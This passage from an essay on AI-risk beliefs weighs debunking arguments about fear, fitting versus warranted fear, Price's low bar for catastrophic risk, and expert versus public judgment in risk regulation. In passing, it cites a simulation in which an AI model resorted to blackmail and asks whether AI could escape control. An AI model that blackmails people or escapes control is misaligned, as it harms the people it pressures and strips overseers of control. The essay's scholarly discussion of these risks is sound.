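3. Someone who learns that a belief arose in this way is not justified in keeping it without other support.
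4. Therefore, people who are calm about AI only for these reasons are not justified in their calm.

Unfamiliarity is a particularly good example of the second step. Someone who has never heard the case for AI catastrophe won't be persuaded by it, however good it is. An investor's hopes likewise depend on share values, which can rise for years before any disaster.

A calm person might point out that predictions of the end of the world have always failed, and a frightened person might point to a simulation in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. Each is giving a reason that other people can examine, whatever the person felt when they first thought of it.

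In a similar dispute, some moral philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs while keeping others. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that this selective use is incompatible with a parallel but broader argument from evolution. Critics who attribute beliefs about AI risk to fear face a milder version of this problem, because their argument against unsupported alarm also applies to unsupported calm, but does not apply to beliefs backed by good evidence.

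Applying the same standard to fear and optimism can justify correcting more for one than the other. If researchers found that fear raised the average estimate of extinction risk by ten points and optimism lowered it by one, it would make sense to correct more for fear. But they have not measured either effect, so anyone who corrects for only one is guessing.

### When fear fits the danger

The debunking argument treats fear as interfering with judgement, but some philosophers, such as Christine Tappolet, compare fear to perception. On this view, a person who meets a wild boar sees that it is brown and feels that it is dangerous, and the feeling can be accurate or mistaken, as eyesight can. Other philosophers object that people must notice a danger before they can fear it, so the fear adds no evidence. The objection seems right for AI. Nobody has met a superhuman machine, so people become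 afraid after hearing a story, an argument or a news report, and their fear is no better supported than whatever prompted it.

*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) distinguishes two ways fear can be right or wrong. Fear is fitting if the danger is real, and warranted if the person's evidence supports believing that it is. Someone who mistakenly but reasonably believes they have won the lottery is warranted in feeling joy, though the joy isn't fitting. A viewer who fears AI only because of *Terminator* lacks warrant, but the fear is fitting if AI is dangerous. A researcher who becomes afraid after years of careful study may have warrant even if AI turns out to be harmless. The debunking argument can only show that fear or belief lacks warrant.

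For this purpose, Blatter defines danger as a non-trivial probability of harm to something valued, meaning one above zero but below certainty. Fear of extinction can therefore be fitting even if extinction is unlikely. People who infer "this will probably happen" from "this frightens me" are making a mistake, even when their fear is fitting.

The paradox in Blatter's title concerns events that have already been settled. An investor's broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and then the investor's phone dies. The money is now either lost or safe, so no real chance of losing it remains, but the investor's fear seems reasonable. Blatter concludes that fear can be warranted even when a person is not justified in thinking that it is fitting. Similarly, undiscovered facts may already determine whether current AI training methods lead to disaster. An expert's estimate of 3 percent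 would then reflect the expert's uncertainty, but it could still be a good reason for fear.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Someone who lowers their estimate after hearing the debunking argument may still think the risk too high to ignore. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely disregard it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they examine many healthy patients to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is a serious error. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing extinction would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so those who want to set the subject aside have the heavier burden of proof. He accuses *Nature* of overlooking this in an editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering.

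Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause the seals in its booster rockets to fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

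The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI, 0.38 percent, is 38,000 times that limit. The college graduates' estimate was also far above the limit when they gave percentages, but their answer of 1 in 30 million was below it. So the way a researcher asks the question can affect whether ordinary people rate the danger as large enough to deserve attention by Price's standard.

Price's rule seems to apply to any story that is terrible enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In one version, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but if even tiny probabilities count, a trillion deaths may outweigh the wallet, and if they don't, the stranger can name a larger number.

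Price accepts that this objection is reasonable and replies that people will have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. He also thinks the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that specialists give are far from tiny. That is a good answer to anyone who compares AI researchers with the mugger, but it depends on estimates that nobody can check against events. People can also ask whether the evidence favours the story over its opposite. Someone could claim, for example, that halting AI will cause extinction because humanity will need it to survive a future plague. If there were no evidence for either this claim or the claim that AI will cause extinction, the two would cancel out, however many deaths each involved. The case for AI catastrophe therefore needs evidence from how AI systems are trained and behave, and its critics should address that evidence.

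A risk can meet a low bar for attention without justifying every precaution. Examining a healthy patient in an emergency room does little harm, whereas stopping AI development could delay useful medicines for years. Price asks his readers to take the danger seriously and study it together with immediate harms, but they cannot decide from his rule alone whether to halt anything.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

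Price borrowed his limit from aviation, but no measurement can establish how much risk of extinction people should accept. Scholars of other dangers have argued for decades about whether experts or the public should make such decisions.

Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, thought public fear made governments spend money badly. He described a vicious circle in which the public misjudges a risk, Congress overreacts, and scientific uncertainty makes the resulting rules look arbitrary, which alarms people further. Zubler (1994) recounts some of his examples in a review of Breyer's book, *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. Cleaning up a waste dump in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million to make the dirt safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp and no children were eating dirt there. A rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion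 per death prevented, while a rule on aircraft cabin fires cost about $100,000 per death prevented.

Breyer wanted a small, prestigious group of civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies. Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had argued in the book that such a group would help democracy, because the public could follow a few clear policy choices more easily than a mass of separate decisions.

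The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also wanted to leave much of risk regulation to insulated experts, who would weigh costs against benefits. In *Misfearing* (2006), he says people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. But he has advised governments that the best way to calm fear of an improbable danger may be to change the subject, since even reassuring discussion can increase concern. Officials can follow that advice only once they know the danger is improbable, and specialists disagree about whether catastrophe from AI is.

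Paul Slovic, whose surveys established the importance of dread, objects that experts cannot keep values out of their figures. In *The Psychology of risk*, he gives the example of American coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee, so mining became safer from the nation's point of view and more dangerous from a union leader's. Even a plain count of deaths involves a value judgement, because it treats people who chose a hazard and profited from it the same as people who did neither. Laypeople asked to estimate annual deaths come fairly close to the technical estimates, but when asked about "risk" they also consider control, consent, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

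Consent is the most relevant of these to AI. Investors and employees of AI companies accept the danger in return for a profit, while most other people have never agreed to it. The choice between ways of counting deaths matters less than it does for coal, because everyone dies in an extinction. Slovic goes further and says that "real risk" does not exist, because all estimates depend on human assumptions. He grants that the dangers are real, however, and whether an AI system would kill people does not depend on anyone's values.

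Dan Kahan, who led the research on numeracy and political bias, defended public feeling on other grounds. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that the fears Sunstein called irrational express people's ideas of a good society, and that handing decisions to experts detaches the law from those ideas. Kahan gives the example of nuclear waste in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. Some people are troubled because they think leaving poisonous waste to later generations reflects badly on their society. Calculating the chance that those generations will find a solution does not address this concern.

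Kahan also tested whether people rely on emotion only because they lack information. If so, emotion should have less influence on people who know more. In an experiment on nanotechnology, about 80 percent of participants had heard little or nothing about the technology, but nearly 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings had more influence on the opinions of better-informed participants. Kahan called the study far from conclusive. People who dislike a technology may read more about it, although feelings also mattered more among participants who had just received information from the researchers.

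Sunstein replied that culture's influence on beliefs about risk is itself a product of limited rationality, and that officials may ignore the public's factual errors while respecting its values. Kahan answered with a decade of research, which he summarises in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). The research found that the people most disposed to careful reasoning were the most divided over contested risks. Later researchers mostly failed to reproduce its numeracy experiment, which weakens Kahan's answer.

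Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that experts have values too. Slovic reports that female members of the British Toxicological Society were far more likely than male members to rate risks to society as moderate or high, a difference that a lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain. But Kahan did not conclude that every public fear deserves respect. A patient who accepts the much larger risks of surgery but dreads catching HIV from the surgeon may be expressing contempt for a group of people, and others can reasonably reject that value.

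Sunstein's distinction between values and errors is useful for AI, even if one doesn't share his confidence in experts. Laypeople have no special authority on whether advanced AI would escape control, so a poll in which 63 percent see at least a moderate risk does not settle that question. People who have studied it and made accurate forecasts about AI deserve more weight. But their expertise does not give them special authority on how large a chance of extinction is worth taking in return for cheaper goods or new medicines, or on whether a company may impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

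A demand for policy combines a judgment about how likely disaster is with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so the two are hard to separate in practice. One person may want to halt AI development because they think disaster is likely, and another because they consider even a 1 percent chance intolerable. Only the first is making a claim that a forecaster could correct. Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger draws on knowledge that most people lack, but his decision to keep building AI despite that danger also depends on how he weighs the possible gains and losses. His expertise gives him no more standing on that question than anyone else whose life is at stake.
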